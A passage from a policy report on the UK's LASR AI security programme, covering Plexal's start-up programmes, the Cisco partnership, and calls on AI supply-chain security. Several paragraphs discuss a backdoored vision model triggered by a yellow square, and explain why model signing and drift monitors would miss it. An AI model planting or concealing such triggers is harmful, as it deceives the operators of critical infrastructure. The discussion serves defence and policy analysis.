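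Plexal had already run several government-backed cyber programmes. The property company Delancey founded it in 2017, and a year later Plexal was running the London Office for Rapid Cybersecurity Advancement (LORCA), a government-funded centre for growing cyber security companies. Its partners there were the consultancy Deloitte and Queen's CSIT, according to the UK Government's *UK cyber security firm joins new scale-up centre*. Plexal later ran a start-up programme for the NCSC, according to NCSC (2024). It also ran Cyber Runway, which the UK Government describes as a "bootcamp" and accelerator for cyber businesses. By November 2021, Plexal was running four of the country's five government-backed cyber programmes, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK's largest cyber start-up accelerator reveals members* (2021).

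LORCA's 72 companies raised £200 million, according to Plexal's *LORCA*. More than 75 companies in the NCSC programme, which has since ended, raised over £526 million, according to Plexal's *NCSC for Startups*. These figures don't show how much the companies would have raised without Plexal's help, because accelerators and investors both pick promising companies.

LORCA received £14.5 million from the government and aimed to raise another £25.5 million elsewhere to spend on helping companies, according to ITPro's *London's latest cyber security hub opens its doors to 72 startups*. The £200 million doesn't show that LORCA met this target, because the companies raised that money for themselves.

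CyberASAP is a scheme that helps academics start cyber security companies. The UK Government's *Evaluation of CyberASAP* (2025) used a survey to separate the scheme's effect from what would have happened anyway, and attributed 70% of the measured return to the scheme. Estimates like this depend on participants judging their own success fairly, but they are more informative than a total. LASR does not appear to have published either a target like LORCA's or an evaluation like this one.

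### LASR Validate

LASR's first programme for small companies ran for six weeks in early 2025. Each company learned about AI security problems in industries such as finance, telecoms and defence, then proposed a proof of concept, a small trial to find out whether an idea works.

Plexal's *LASR Validate begins* names the six companies:

- Aeris-UK had a simulation tool for finding weaknesses in systems and estimating the risks.
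- eCora put software into a sealed container, so that it could run on a computer its owner did not trust.
- Fendr monitored what employees typed into AI tools, to stop confidential data from leaking.
- Fuzzy Labs built open-source software for putting AI models into use.
- Pytilia used feedback from human analysts to cut the number of false alarms that AI models raise.
- Syncrosis had a platform that combined intelligence from different systems and detected malicious inputs to AI.

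The companies' products varied a lot in how directly they dealt with AI security. Fendr's and Syncrosis's were clearly about it, whereas Pytilia's was mainly about making AI more useful to analysts.

The companies were due to present their proposals at a showcase. Plexal promised some of them a place on a follow-on programme, where they would design the trial with a partner from industry or government. It does not appear to have announced who was chosen or whether the follow-on went ahead. LASR later wrote that Validate had "demonstrated the value" of this kind of support and had informed its later programmes, but gave no figures for trials, sales or investment. Six weeks is very little time to produce any of these, so their absence is little evidence of whether the companies benefited.

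### The agreement with Cisco

Cisco, an American company that sells networking equipment and security software, became LASR's first technology partner in May 2025. McFadden called the agreement a "trailblazer where others can follow". The UK Government promised "challenges across the UK", in particular with the NCSC, and a demonstrator in the North West of England. A demonstrator is a working display that shows possible customers what a technology does.

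The government did not publish a sum for Cisco's contribution, although the same press release gave amounts for several public commitments, including the extra £7 million for LASR, £8 million for Ukraine's cyber defences and £1.1 million to protect an election in Moldova. Ministers usually like to publicise large private investments, so Cisco had probably not promised much cash.

In *Strengthening AI Security*, Cisco offered "global expertise" and said it would work with LASR's universities and small companies. Cisco's *Building Trustworthy AI* (2025) adds "investment alignment" without explaining it. This could mean new money, or just that Cisco would consider LASR's priorities when spending its existing budget.

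The competitions went ahead, but there is no published sign that anyone has built the demonstrator. LASR's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* still describes the work in the North West in the future tense. Plexal's team in the region works from a digital security hub in Manchester, which would be a natural place for a demonstrator, but none of the partners appears to have named a site. The demonstrator could have been built without publicity, particularly if it shows government users something sensitive.

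### The two opportunity calls

Cisco and Plexal's first competition, which LASR calls an opportunity call, was about AI agents. Plexal planned it as a ten-week programme from late August to the end of October 2025, with funding, mentoring and access to tools for the winners. Applicants could work on three problems: how agents find and identify each other, how they use confidential data safely, and how to protect the systems that run them. Plexal later said it had found "a group of novel companies", but does not appear to have named them.

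The second call, on AI supply chains, is much better documented. LASR's *Plexal and Cisco call on UK SMEs to secure AI supply chain* (2025) announced it on 1 December. Plexal ran the competition, which was open to small and medium-sized companies headquartered in the UK. Applicants had to propose a project and suggest how they would use the funding.

The winners had eight weeks, from 23 February to 17 April 2026. In *AI Supply Chain Security*, LASR promised them funding, mentoring from Cisco, technical guidance from its project team, free desks in Stratford and a test harness for trying out their products. LASR does not appear to have published how much money each company received. It named only Cisco as the sponsor when it invited applications, but Plexal named both Cisco and the government when it announced the winners, so it is unclear how much of the programme Cisco paid for.

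All three problem areas concerned AI in critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and waterworks.

**Securing AI "at the edge"** means protecting AI that runs on a device such as a camera or a drone instead of in a data centre. If the camera at the power station's gate runs the vehicle model on its own chip, a thief who takes the camera may be able to copy the model. The chip may also be too weak to run thorough security checks. LASR suggested that companies develop automatic updates for such devices, with a way to return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

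One suggestion for checking where AI components come from was to sign models cryptographically. The developer would run the model's file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then sign the fingerprint with a secret key. The power station's engineers would calculate the fingerprint of the file they had downloaded and use the developer's public key to check it against the signed one. If an attacker had changed even one number in the model before it reached them, the check would fail.

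This would not protect the engineers from the yellow square, because the developer would unknowingly sign a model that already contained the backdoor. Signing also stops working when engineers adapt a model, because that changes its numbers and therefore its fingerprint. LASR also asked for ways to prove that one model was derived from another, which would help with adapted models.

LASR did not want projects on standards for AI bills of materials, which it considered already "well-supported". One of the gaps GCSCC found in these lists is that it is difficult to prove a component matches its entry, and signatures could still help with that.

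A model can become less accurate as conditions change, and an attacker can also cause this deliberately. LASR wanted tools that would keep testing a model for as long as it was in use. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm if the camera reported thirty ambulances a day instead of the usual one. It would probably miss a single lorry with a yellow square, because one extra ambulance isn't unusual.

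Plexal announced three winners. Mind Foundry, which grew out of the University of Oxford, turns sensor data into information for defence and national security. Secure Agentics makes software that watches AI agents and intervenes when they misbehave. Tikos Technologies analyses models by tracing which parts become active as they work.

Tikos's approach seems closest to the power station's problem. A yellow square might activate parts of the model that ordinary lorries don't, revealing the backdoor. But the engineers would probably need a picture containing the square to see this. Plexal did not publish what each company planned to build or which problem area it had chosen.

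The programme was due to end with a demonstration to Cisco and LASR, presumably on 17 April, the last day companies had to attend in person. LASR (2026) said a group of its small companies was due at the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow the following week to meet government departments and possible partners. Neither Plexal nor LASR appears to have published what the three winners demonstrated or whether anyone has bought it.

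Sources give conflicting deadlines for the calls. For the supply chain call, LASR told applicants the deadline was 17 December 2025, but Plexal announced 5 January 2026. The January date is more likely to be the final one, because Plexal also invited applicants to a question session on 18 December. For the agents call, Cisco gave 9 July 2025 at the time, but LASR (2025) gives 15 September, about three weeks after the programme was due to start.

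LASR's website later gave a third set of dates, all in 2026, and showed the supply chain call as open until July, three months after the programme had ended. The site also lists a past call on "AI Infrastructure Security" with a deadline of 2 March 2026. This could have been a third competition, but neither Plexal nor Cisco appears to have announced one, and the other dates on the page are unreliable.

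### What companies have added

Staff time is the companies' best-documented contribution. Microsoft, Lloyds Banking Group, BAE Systems, Cisco and SureCloud sent people to the September 2025 workshop that informed the supply chain report by Plexal and GCSCC. Fortinet and a few other companies answered the survey. People from Dell and several start-ups have also spoken at LASR's panel evenings.

This help was useful but small. The workshop had 17 participants, some from the government and LASR's own partners. Even if it lasted a whole day, they gave about three and a half working weeks between them. Cisco has given more, mentoring companies and producing a white paper on AI supply chains with Plexal and government partners. Dunne (2026), in *Securing the Future*, calls the paper the result of a year-long collaboration with LASR.

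There is much less evidence that companies have contributed cash. Cisco's sponsorship of the two calls may have included some, but the only sums on record are the government's. None of the partners appears to have published an amount for company funding, or an example of a company paying for a LASR researcher or doctoral student.

It is even harder to tell how much private capital LASR has attracted to start-ups. Nine small companies are known to have taken part in Validate or the supply chain call. Their filings at Companies House, the public register, could show whether they have issued new shares since then, but not why investors bought them. LASR could ask the companies and their investors, as the CyberASAP evaluators did with a survey. It could also compare the companies with applicants that narrowly missed out.

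McFadden hoped that other companies would follow Cisco, but LASR does not appear to have announced a second technology partner. It may be negotiating with other companies, or working with some that don't want publicity. Still, the published evidence shows that companies have participated much more than they have invested. If the catalytic model was meant to get companies to pay for a substantial share of LASR's research, there is no sign yet that it has worked.

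### Whether a sponsor should help choose the problems

LASR has not published who wrote the problem areas for the two calls, but the first call shows Cisco's influence. In it, LASR asked for ways to keep impostors out of networks of AI agents, "drawing from Cisco's Internet of Agents initiative", a project to help agents from different companies work together.

A company like Cisco is useful to involve because it knows what its customers worry about, which academics may not. Its engineers can tell a start-up early that a product won't work on a real network. A start-up that solves a problem Cisco cares about also has a possible first customer, which small security companies often lack.

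The main risk is that public money goes to problems that suit the sponsor. Cisco's *AI Supply Chain Risk Management* describes software the company already sells to scan AI models for malicious components. Dunne, a Cisco director, argues that lists of components go out of date quickly and that organisations need continuous checks instead, then promotes Cisco's tools for real-time monitoring. The argument may well be right, since developers update models often. But a company that sells monitoring has a reason to prefer it to, say, a free standard that makes monitoring less necessary. It also has little reason to suggest research into weaknesses in its own products.

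Start-ups face a different risk, because they have to show their ideas to a much larger company that could copy them. Plexal's promise about intellectual property applies to the LASR Hub, and LASR does not appear to have published any terms that bind Cisco. Some founders would accept this risk for the chance of a contract.

The supply chain call is less concerning than the one on agents. LASR had assigned Oxford to study AI supply chains six months before Cisco joined, so Cisco did not introduce the subject. Many of the suggested projects, such as signing models or returning to an earlier version, would help an infrastructure operator whichever company supplied its network.

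It seems reasonable to let a sponsor suggest problems, as long as someone without a product to sell makes the final choice. The NCSC would be well placed to do this and may already do so. LASR could reassure applicants fairly easily by publishing the judges' names and the sponsor's rights over the results. A second sponsor that competes with Cisco would also help, because each would have a reason to object to problems that favoured the other.
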